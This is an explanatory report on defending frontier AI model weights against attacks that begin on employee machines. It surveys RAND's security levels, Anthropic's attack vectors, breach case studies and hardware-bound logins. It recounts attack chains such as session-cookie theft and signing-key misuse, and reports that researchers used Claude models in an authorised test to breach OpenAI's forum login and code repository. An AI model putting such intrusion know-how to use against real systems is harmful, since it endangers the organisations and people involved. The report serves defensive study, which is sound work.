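# Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights from Compromised Employee Machines

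## Model weights, employee machines and what counts as evidence

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a network and adjusts these numbers until the network predicts well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. They are among the most valuable secrets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable ("frontier") models.

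One way to reach model weights is through an endpoint, meaning a laptop, phone or other device that an employee works on. An intruder takes over the device and uses the employee's access to move toward the servers that hold the weights. Breaches at other software companies have begun this way. AI developers have adopted many controls against such attacks, but it is harder to say which of them have ever stopped one.

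### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

Model weights appeal to thieves mostly because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. A study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

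A thief can also run the model on other computers, outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards, for as long as they like. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the reason to guard weights in particular.

After an ordinary breach, a company can cancel passwords and issue new keys, which makes the stolen ones worthless, but it cannot disable a copied model, which works as well on the thief's servers as on the company's. By 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model and thought a second arguably counted too. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak is publicly known to have begun with a hacked laptop. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

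RAND lists five environments where model weights need protection. The first is training, where a large cluster of chips produces the weights. The second is research, where staff adjust and study trained models. The third is the company's internal use of its models, and the fourth is running them for customers on servers that have to stay online. In the fifth, a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. An attacker can steal a forgotten copy from any of these environments, even if the others are well secured.

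### From a laptop to the weights

Few employees need to download the weights. Most work with them through programs, which they reach through a series of systems: their own machine, a login service, code repositories and build systems, the training cluster, and the storage that holds the weights. An intruder who controls an employee's machine gains a different kind of access at each step.

The intruder can get whatever the employee sees and types on the machine, including files, messages, saved passwords and open browser windows. The intruder can also wait for the employee to log in to a system the intruder wants to reach.

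Most companies use single sign-on, where one login opens many internal services. After the login, a service issues a session token, a piece of data that spares the user from logging in again. An intruder who copies the token may be able to get into every service the employee can open, without learning a password.

Code repositories hold the company's source code. An intruder with read access can learn how the internal systems work and sometimes finds a password left in a file. Write access is worse because build systems turn source code into running software, so a malicious change that gets through review can end up on machines the intruder never logged in to.

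Researchers submit jobs to the training cluster, and some of those jobs have to load the weights, so an intruder with a researcher's rights may be able to run code alongside them. At weight storage, the concern is exfiltration, which means copying the data out of the company's systems without permission. An employee may have no standing access to the stored weights for an intruder to inherit. Anthropic says that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires. An intruder on that employee's laptop would be able to request this permission.

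RAND concludes from this that measures against disloyal employees also work against outsiders who masquerade as employees or take over their devices. An intruder on a trusted machine looks like an insider to the systems further down the chain.

An incident in mid-2026 shows how far someone can get through the middle links. Three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, looked for flaws at OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the single sign-on system behind employees' forum accounts also managed their access to sensitive internal systems. The researchers took over an employee's ChatGPT account, and from there reached that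 person's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then the company's main internal code repository. This took less than 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They proposed one harmless change as proof and stopped. Because employees connect other services to these AI tools, Hacktron believed it could have reached Slack and email too.

The researchers got in through the login link, using tokens they found on the forum server, and never touched an employee's machine. They did not reach weights either. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese-language article by 张 that relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who say the repository holds none. Deutscher dates the events to June, but 张 dates them to July. Plumb reports that the researchers stopped short of reading source code, whereas 张 says they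 opened files before they realised that the contents might be sensitive.

### RAND's vocabulary

Much of the current language of weight security comes from the RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways of taking the weights or getting closer to them. These fall into nine categories, ranging from unauthorised code and compromised credentials to bribery and military takeover. Most of the vectors have documented real-world uses. RAND also included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that never became public.

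Many of the 38 attack vectors can begin at an employee's machine. For example, an employee may have put off a software update, a caller may talk an employee into handing over a login, or a product the company relies on may contain malicious code.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), each with all the abilities of the classes below it. A system reaches one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, if it can probably withstand the matching class.

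| Level | What the system should withstand | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
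| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can likely thwart its attackers.

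Each level has a list of measures. For storing the weights, these range from basic encryption at SL1 to a completely isolated network at SL5. To build the lists, RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. A measure against a given vector generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. The experts rated eight vectors as infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that builds for SL3 can therefore implement every measure on its list and still lack defenses against those eight vectors.

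These are expert opinions. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also said that the benchmarks were not a compliance regime, but people still use the levels as grades. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. Anthropic disputes how the report characterises the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

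### Anthropic's six attack vectors

Anthropic's May 2025 report works from a shorter list. The company published it when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 Security Standard, which aims to protect weights against most attackers but leaves out, among others, states that target the company specifically. The report names six vectors:

1. Compromise of employee devices, through malicious files, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their logins) or plain theft of the device.
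2. Supply chain attacks on the software libraries, development tools, build systems and cloud providers that Anthropic relies on.
3. Physical attacks, such as a break-in at an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercion of an employee.
4. Compromise of cloud-hosted systems, including servers that face the internet and cloud resources that someone has set up wrongly.
5. Privilege escalation, where an attacker with limited access expands it.
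6. Exfiltration of sensitive data over the network, from a compromised device or through an outside service.

The first four are ways in, the fifth is movement from there toward the target, and the sixth is the theft itself. An attack that starts on a laptop would normally need the first, fifth and sixth, so the defender has several chances to stop it. Employee devices are listed first, but Anthropic gives no probabilities, so the order is weak evidence about which way in is most likely.

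### Four grades of evidence

Nearly every security control sounds sensible on paper. What separates them is the kind of evidence behind each one, and that evidence comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. The control stopped a recorded attack. Somebody tried, the control blocked them, and a company, an investigator or a court has described both facts.
2. The control limited the damage of a recorded attack. The intruder got in but reached less, or stayed for less time, because of it.
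3. The control held up in a test, with hired or invited attackers.
4. A company says that it has the control, or a standard requires it.

First-grade evidence is rare, partly because attacks that fail at the first obstacle seldom make the news, and the company may never find out what the attacker was after. The public record is heavily skewed toward successful attacks, so a lack of first-grade evidence counts only mildly against a control.

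Test results depend on who did the testing, and they can go out of date quickly. A standard memory protection on OpenAI's forum stopped the first version of Hacktron's attack. By Deutscher's account, Anthropic released a stronger Claude model the next day, and the researchers used it to get past the protection.

Most of what AI developers have published falls in the fourth grade. Anthropic, for example, blocks unapproved software on its employees' machines and writes that industry experience has shown such controls to be "particularly effective". That may well be right, but Anthropic's report describes no attack that the control stopped, so the claim stays in the fourth grade until a case or a test supports it.

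When an intruder breaches a company but never reaches its most valuable data, this is weak evidence that the company's defences work, because the intruder may never have looked for that data. Suppose that 1 in 20 intruders at an AI company wants the weights, and that all of those would get them if nothing stood in the way. Then 19 in 20 breaches would end without weight theft even if the weights had no protection, compared with 20 in 20 if the protection were perfect. One breach that stops short of the weights therefore raises the odds of perfect protection over no protection by a factor of only 20/19, or about 5%.

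Such a breach counts as evidence for a control only if the record shows that the intruder tried to reach the weights, could otherwise have done so, and was stopped by the control. Hacktron's breach of OpenAI fails this test because the researchers chose to stop.

### Has anyone stolen weights this way?

News searches in early December 2026 found no public account of anyone stealing a frontier developer's weights through an employee's machine. They did find reports of attempts to obtain AI developers' secrets in other ways. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said AI companies based in China were using distillation against US frontier models. Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. US officials call this copying of intellectual property,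 according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026), but it produces an imitation of the model rather than the weights and doesn't require access to an employee's machine. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes federal charges that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. That allegation concerns confidential conversations about the company's technology.

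The absence of a known case offers some reassurance, but not much. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

So the evidence has to come mostly from other software companies. This works reasonably well for the early links of the chain, because AI developers use the same kinds of laptops, login services, code repositories and build tools as other companies. RAND also uses such evidence, including the breach of LastPass, a password manager company. That breach started with media software on an employee's personal computer, where a fix available for more than two years had not been installed.

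The comparison is weaker for systems closer to the weights, and the largest difference is in the attackers. Criminals who break into an ordinary software company usually want money or something they can sell, and they may move on if progress is slow. A state that wants a frontier model has more patience and far more resources. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, says large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. A control that deterred a criminal gang in 2023 may do little against an intelligence service, and the Hacktron case suggests that subscriptions to AI tools also let three people do more than they could before.

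The weights of a frontier model can run to terabytes, while source code and customer records can be small enough to steal unnoticed. A limit on outbound data might therefore protect weights even though it would have made no difference in most of the breaches on record, so we can't use those breaches to judge whether it would work.

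## How stolen logins led from an engineer's computer to production systems

In several publicly known breaches, attackers have completed the early steps of the attack chain, from an employee's machine to the systems behind the login page. Four breaches from 2022 and 2023, at CircleCI, LastPass, Okta and Microsoft, are documented in unusual detail. Each company held keys or logins on which many other organisations depended.

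CircleCI, Okta, LastPass and Microsoft each investigated their own breaches and published their findings. A UK regulator later reviewed the LastPass breach, and a US government board reviewed Microsoft's. Both were more critical of the companies than the companies had been of themselves. Similar reviews might well make CircleCI and Okta look somewhat worse too.

### CircleCI: past the second factor

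CircleCI builds and tests other companies' software, so it holds many of its customers' secrets, such as the keys and tokens that give access to their other systems.

According to CircleCI, malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the antivirus software did not detect it. The engineer used two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The malware got around both steps by copying the session cookie, where the browser stores the session token, after the engineer had logged in. The intruder could then use the copy to pose as the engineer from another location.

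The engineer regularly generated access tokens for production systems, the live systems that serve customers, as part of their job, so the intruder could generate them too. CircleCI believes the intruder explored the systems on 19 December. On 22 December the intruder copied customers' tokens, keys and environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include passwords. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data in storage, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

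CircleCI was first warned by a customer, who reported suspicious activity on GitHub, the code-hosting service, on 29 December, 13 days after the infection and a week after the theft. Two days later, CircleCI began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens. By 4 January 2023 it had worked out how the intruder got in. It shut off the engineer's access that afternoon and, about two hours later, production access for nearly everyone else. Its last record of the intruder in the production systems is from 22 December, so the shutdown came too late to stop any of the known theft.

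CircleCI told its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems. The true number may be higher, because CircleCI cannot see whether a thief used the secrets elsewhere.

The company has since added more authentication steps for the few employees who kept production access. It says these will help even if someone steals another session that has already passed two-factor login. It also promised to make permissions expire sooner. There is no record of either measure stopping an attack.

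### LastPass: three keys and a home computer

LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022 it stored backups of its customer database with Amazon Web Services. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reading those backups required an access key to open the storage and a backup key to decrypt the contents. LastPass kept the backup key in encrypted form among its source code. Only four senior employees had the third key needed to decrypt it, which they kept in their work password vaults.

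This was a reasonable arrangement on paper, since no single theft would yield all three. The intruder collected them from two different people.

The intruder first broke into a LastPass software developer's company-issued MacBook. After the developer logged in properly with a second factor, the intruder used that login to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the encrypted backup key. On 11 August 2022, the developer's account triggered an automatic alert by attempting something it had no permission to do. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day and hired the security firm Mandiant the day after. Investigators never found out how the intruder got into the laptop, partly because the intruder had covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time.

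The second break-in had already begun on 12 August, when an intruder took over the home computer of one of the four key-holders through the engineer's out-of-date copy of Plex, a media streaming program, and installed malware that recorded keystrokes. LastPass allowed employees to link their personal and work vaults so that one master password opened both. The intruder captured that password and got past the second factor with a stolen cookie that marked the browser as a trusted device. The engineer's work vault held the access key and the key that unlocked the backup key.

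LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the intruder used information from the first break-in to pick targets for the second, but the ICO left open the possibility that there were several intruders.

Between 19 August and 22 September, the thief copied the backups. LastPass did not detect this until 15 October, when another automatic alert fired, 64 days after the home computer was compromised. The alert went to a mailing list on which only one address belonged to a LastPass employee. The others belonged to staff at GoTo, a business that had recently separated from LastPass, and the two companies were confused about which of them was responsible for responding. LastPass's own security team first heard of the alert on 2 November, 18 days after it fired and a week after the intruder's last recorded activity on 26 October.

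The intruder was also hard to spot because they used a real employee's login for everything they did. According to LastPass's advisory, as quoted by the technology site MakeUseOf, investigators at first found it difficult to distinguish the intruder's actions from "ongoing legitimate activity".

The thief got email and internet addresses for 1,631,410 people in the UK alone, and phone numbers or home addresses for some of them. GoTo lost encrypted backups and an encryption key from the same storage, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half the £2,696,745 it had first proposed.

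The thief copied the vaults of about 1.2 million LastPass customers in the UK, but each customer's master password protects the contents, and LastPass never holds that password. When the ICO (2025) announced the fine, it said there was no evidence that the hackers had decrypted customer passwords. But a thief with a copy can keep guessing weak master passwords indefinitely, and TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* mentions researchers who have linked a string of later six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach.

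LastPass let employees into its internal network only from company laptops, but they could open their work vaults in a browser on any machine. The ICO found that LastPass should have restricted the most sensitive vaults to company-managed devices and kept work and personal accounts separate. It thought the device restriction would have significantly reduced the risk but not removed it, and noted that the developer in the first break-in had been using a company laptop.

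### Okta: a work password in a personal account

Okta runs login services for other companies. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files in Okta's customer support system. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced this to a service account, a login meant for a program rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved in that Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely broke into either the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices, but does not know which.

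The service account could view and update support cases. Customers attach recordings of their browser traffic to these cases so that support staff can see what went wrong, and some of the recordings contained session tokens that still worked. The intruder obtained files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of the customers.

Okta took more than two weeks to trace the intrusion after a customer first reported it. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, one day after the intrusion began, but Okta suspected that 1Password had a malware or phishing problem. BeyondTrust, another security company, complained on 2 October, and a third customer did so on 12 October. Okta's investigators were checking who had opened which support cases, but the intruder had gone to a separate list of files, which produces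 a different kind of log entry. Okta missed those entries for 14 days. On 13 October BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used, which helped Okta find the service account on 16 October. Okta disabled the account the next day.

Okta then revoked the session tokens in the stolen files it knew about. On 18 October it noticed that its logs were missing the intruder's final hours of activity, and on 19 October it found more stolen files and revoked the tokens in those too. But on 18 October someone had already used a token from an Okta support ticket to enter Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with administrator rights. The token was probably in one of the files Okta had not yet found.

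Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare detected this intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified the company. The intruder had taken over two employee accounts on Cloudflare's Okta system but had not reached customer data or the production network.

### Cloudflare: the four credentials nobody replaced

After this, Cloudflare set out to replace every credential that the Okta breach had exposed, thousands in total. It missed four (one token and three service accounts) because its staff wrongly believed they were unused. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Cloudflare replaced at least 99.8% of them.

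*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Cloudflare's executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder used the remaining credentials to get in. The intruder, whom Cloudflare believes worked for a state, began testing the credentials on 14 November 2023 and entered the company's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. They searched for words such as "secret" and "token" and read tickets about replacing credentials and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. One of the four accounts had administrator rights over the bug tracker, and on 16 November the intruder used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. On 22 November they installed remote-control software on the bug tracker's server. They viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and downloaded 76 to that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the 76 had been copied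 out of its network, but it treated them as stolen.

On 23 November, the intruder added a service account to an administrators' group, which triggered an automatic alert two minutes later. Security staff began investigating within 12 minutes of the alert and disabled the account within 35. The intruder's last activity was the following morning, ten days after the first probe.

The intruder tried to reach Cloudflare's build system, release management system, network configuration and a console server in a new data centre in São Paulo, but the company's logs show that every attempt failed. Cloudflare credits access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys with containing the intrusion. The security firm CrowdStrike independently assessed the intrusion and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

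This is good evidence, and better than any from the other breaches, because the record shows that the intruder tried to go further and could not. Prince and colleagues do not say which control blocked which attempt, so the result can only be credited to the three together. They list AI models among the things that the intruder did not reach, but they report no attempt to reach any.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Cloudflare had thwarted a phishing campaign the year before. In this clean-up, the company replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It also replaced the São Paulo equipment, even though the manufacturers had inspected it and found nothing. The work was Cloudflare's top priority for over a month.

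### Storm-0558: a missing key and missing logs

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major incidents.

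The group had a signing key, so it did not need to steal the victims' logins. A login service signs each token it issues with a secret key, and other services accept the token if the signature is valid. Anyone with the key can make a valid token for any user it covers. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Because of a separate flaw, business and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

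The only known earlier intrusion by Storm-0558 into Microsoft began with an engineer's computer. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on that device. The group captured an authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. A Microsoft spokesperson attributed the token's capture to token-stealing malware, according to TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*. The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021, and the group looked for documents on how Microsoft manages its cloud and its users' identities.

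Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes what the company considered the most probable way the attackers got the key. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021, and the automatic snapshot of the crash included the key by mistake. Staff then moved the snapshot to the corporate network to study it, and the engineer's account could open it there. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

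Microsoft had never actually found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still considers it most likely that an error let the key leave its protected environment and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Board found no specific evidence for this. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, but after nine months it could not say how or when the group had obtained the key.

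In the 2021 intrusion, an employee's compromised machine gave the attackers access to a corporate network, but how they stole the key remains unexplained. The main reason for connecting the two events is that the same group did both. The connection is plausible, but the evidence available today would look the same if the group had stolen the key at some other time, by a route that nobody recorded. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years.

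Noticing the email theft also depended on logs. The State Department found it on 15 June 2023, 31 days after the first known access. Its security team had written an alert that compared the programs opening mailboxes with those that normally did. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, so it could not look back at what had happened to its own mail. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department. It first suspected ordinary theft of tokens from victims' devices, and on that advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering phones and other devices that turned out to be irrelevant.

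### The four side by side

| Breach | Credential taken | Privilege inherited | Days to detection | Control that was absent | Control that limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI | Session that had passed two-factor login | Creating access tokens for production | 13, by a customer | Further check before production access | None on record before the theft; customers' secrets replaced afterwards |
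| LastPass (second break-in) | Master password and trusted-device cookie | Keys to the customer backups | 64 to the first alert, 82 until the security team knew | Company-managed devices only; separate work and personal accounts | Vault encryption with keys LastPass never held |
| Okta | Service account password | Viewing and updating support cases | 1 to a customer's report, 18 until Okta found the account | Block on personal browser profiles; alerts on file downloads | Revoking the stolen session tokens |
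| Cloudflare, through Okta | One token and three service accounts | Administrator rights over the bug tracker; access to code | 9, by its own alert | Complete replacement of exposed credentials | Access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys |
| Storm-0558 | Engineer's token in 2021; signing key at an unknown time | The engineer's corporate access; then almost any Microsoft-hosted mailbox | 31 for the email theft, by a customer; unknown for the key | Automatic key replacement; a check that Microsoft had issued the token | The State Department's alert; cancelling the key |

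The entries for absent controls come partly from what each company changed afterwards and partly from the judgements of regulators and investigators. None of these controls has been tested against a repeat of the same attack, so the entries are informed opinion about what would have helped. The Storm-0558 entry has slightly more support, because the Board found that other large cloud companies already used such controls. Google, for example, records its tokens in a database wherever it can, so a forged token has no matching record.

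### An employee's standing rights

At CircleCI, LastPass, Okta and Cloudflare, the intruder mostly did things the company had already authorized someone to do. CircleCI's engineer could create production tokens at any time, whether or not the work called for it. The four LastPass employees always had the unlocking key in their vaults, and Okta's service account could read support cases at any hour. Whoever takes over an account with standing rights like these gets all of them at once. Microsoft's engineer fits the pattern too, but the forged tokens of 2023 don't, because no employee was supposed to be able to make them.

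Two-factor login did not help much against these intrusions. CircleCI, LastPass and Cloudflare all used it, but the intruders got in through sessions, cookies or service accounts that had already passed the check or were never subject to it. A device-bound session, which works only while the device proves it holds a particular hardware key, is meant to prevent some of these attacks.

Giving fewer people the dangerous rights reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. LastPass had limited them to four people, and an intruder still compromised one of the four. Suppose a determined attacker has a 10% chance of getting into any one key-holder's computer, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of getting into at least one is about 99% with 40 key-holders and 34% with four. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size therefore cuts the risk only to about a third, and the attacker may also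 put more effort into each person when there are fewer to target.

The other remedy is to make the rights temporary. CircleCI has promised this, and Anthropic says it already works this way for employees who need its weights. An intruder posing as the employee then has to request access, and other people can see the request. We can't judge from these breaches how well this works, because none of the reports on them describes an intruder who ran into such a limit.

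### Noticing the intruder

Outsiders raised the alarm at CircleCI, Okta and Microsoft. At LastPass and CircleCI, the thief had finished copying the data before anyone noticed. For the LastPass backups, the gap was 23 days. Detection would have had to come much sooner to save any of the data. At Okta, the first report came early enough, but two more weeks passed because investigators were reading the wrong log entries.

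The alerts that did work each caught a departure from normal activity. LastPass was alerted when an account tried things outside its permissions or usual behaviour, Cloudflare when an account joined an administrators' group, and the State Department when an unfamiliar program opened mailboxes. Intruders went unnoticed as long as they did only what the employee usually did. When employees have broad standing rights, more behaviour counts as normal, so these alerts are weaker. Narrow rights limit what an intruder can do and make it easier to notice attempts to do more.

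An alert also needs an owner. LastPass had the right one on 15 October and lost 18 days to a mailing list.

### Replacing what was stolen

All of these companies replaced or revoked credentials afterwards, but the results varied a good deal. Microsoft's effort has the clearest evidence of success. Almost immediately after it cancelled the stolen signing key, Microsoft saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing for the same mailboxes. The group evidently still wanted the mail but had lost its access, so cancelling the key meets the standard of evidence that a control limited a recorded attack.

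Replacing keys quickly can still fail if the intruder has access elsewhere, as happened at LastPass. The company issued new access keys between 16 and 18 August 2022, but on 20 August the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which held the access key. LastPass also did not replace the encrypted backup key because it assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that nobody outside the group of four could decrypt it.

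Okta and Cloudflare instead struggled to work out what to replace. Okta's first list of stolen files was incomplete because its logs were missing entries, and Cloudflare's list was complete but wrong about four entries. A company can replace credentials within hours if it knows exactly which ones an employee's machine could reach; otherwise it has to replace all of them, as Cloudflare eventually did.

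### Where these cases fall in an AI developer's chain

In the CircleCI breach, the attacker went through the first two links in the chain, the employee's machine and the login service, and then directly to production. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the compromised employee is an engineer whose daily work includes granting access to the servers that train or run models. For CircleCI's customers, the same breach compromised a later link, the build system.

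The Okta and Storm-0558 attacks both involved the login service. An AI developer that buys this service from a supplier could, like Okta's customers, have sessions stolen even if nothing is wrong with its own machines. Storm-0558 was more serious because the attacker could forge logins instead of stealing them. Cloudflare's intruder reached internal documents and code repositories and stopped at the build system.

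Of these cases, the LastPass breach most resembles a theft of model weights. The first break-in reached the code repositories, and the second reached storage through one of the few people with access to it. The thief took a backup rather than the live database, which fits RAND's warning about copies that get less attention than the original.

Encryption protected LastPass's vaults because the company did not have the keys. CircleCI did have its keys, as did LastPass for the rest of its backups, and in both cases the intruder found them. Encryption protects model weights less well than it protected the vaults, because an AI developer's own servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

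No intruder in these cases went through anything like a training cluster, so they leave that link untested.

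## Credentials tied to hardware

Most of the credentials stolen in those breaches worked as well on the intruder's computer as on the employee's. A hardware-bound credential is meant to prevent this by keeping the secret inside a physical key or a security chip, which can use it but doesn't release it. Companies can protect logins this way and, more recently, the sessions that follow, but there is much better evidence that this works for logins.

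### How the login works

The main system for logins tied to hardware is FIDO2. Browsers and websites use the part of it called WebAuthn. The W3C, the web's standards body, published the latest version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August.

An employee registers a security key, a small hardware device, with a site. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge. When the employee touches the device, it creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays inside the device, and a public key, which goes to the server. The device signs data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The server stores the public key with the employee's account, so a thief who copies the server's database cannot use it to log in.

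Each later login has five steps:

1. The server sends a new random challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, which contains the challenge and the address of the site that asked for the login. The browser fills in the address itself, so a web page cannot supply a false one.
3. The browser computes a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
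4. The employee touches the key. The key assembles the authenticator data, which include a hash of the site's domain, a mark that a person was present and a counter. It then signs these data together with the hash from step 3.
5. The server checks the result against the public key it stored at registration.

In symbols, the signature is

Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

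where ‖ means "joined end to end" and SHA-256 is the hash function.

The server has to confirm that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address and the domain are its own, that a person was present and that the signature is valid. If any check fails, the server rejects the login. Because the challenge is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse a recorded signature. The server can also check whether the counter has risen since the previous login. If it hasn't, somebody may have cloned the key, although W3C treats this as a signal and not as proof.

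WebAuthn allows the private key to be held in software as well as hardware. It also allows synced passkeys, which a user can have on several devices. Syncing may make a work login depend on the security of a personal account. Okta appears to have lost its service account password through this kind of dependence. To avoid it, a company can check the authenticator data, which show whether a credential can be backed up, and at registration it can request signed evidence of what kind of device made the key.

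### Why a fake site fails

Suppose a company's login page is at login.example.com, and an attacker sets up a copy at example-login.com. An employee types a password into the copy. The attacker immediately enters that password on the real page, receives a challenge and passes it to the fake page, which asks the employee's browser to have it signed.

The browser is on example-login.com, so it can only use credentials registered for that domain. The employee has none, so the key signs nothing.

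Suppose the employee had earlier been tricked into registering the same security key with the fake site. The security key would have created a separate private key for that site and would sign with it. The browser would also write example-login.com into the client data. When the attacker forwarded the result, the real server would find the wrong address, the wrong domain and a signature that doesn't match the public key on file. The attacker could edit the address, but that would change the hash of the client data, so the signature would no longer match the data either.

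A six-digit code from a phone has none of these properties. It is valid no matter where the employee types it, so the attacker can pass it on.

All of this depends on the browser being uncompromised. It works against a fake website, but not necessarily against an intruder who controls the employee's machine.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

In July 2022, attackers texted links to fake Okta login pages to employees of many technology companies. Two of the targets, Twilio and Cloudflare, published detailed accounts. Twilio sells communication services, such as text messaging, to other businesses.

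Cloudflare (2022) says the messages reached at least 76 of its employees in under a minute, on work and personal phones. The attackers had registered the fake domain less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent each password to the attackers immediately, then asked for a one-time code, which they could have used before it expired. Three employees entered their passwords. Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but without the hardware keys, and that every attempt failed.

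Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says that some employees entered their credentials in response to phishing messages, and that the attackers used those credentials to reach internal administrative tools and customer data.

| | Twilio | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Hundreds, to current and former employees | Over 100, to at least 76 employees and some relatives |
| Employees who entered credentials | "Some" | 3 |
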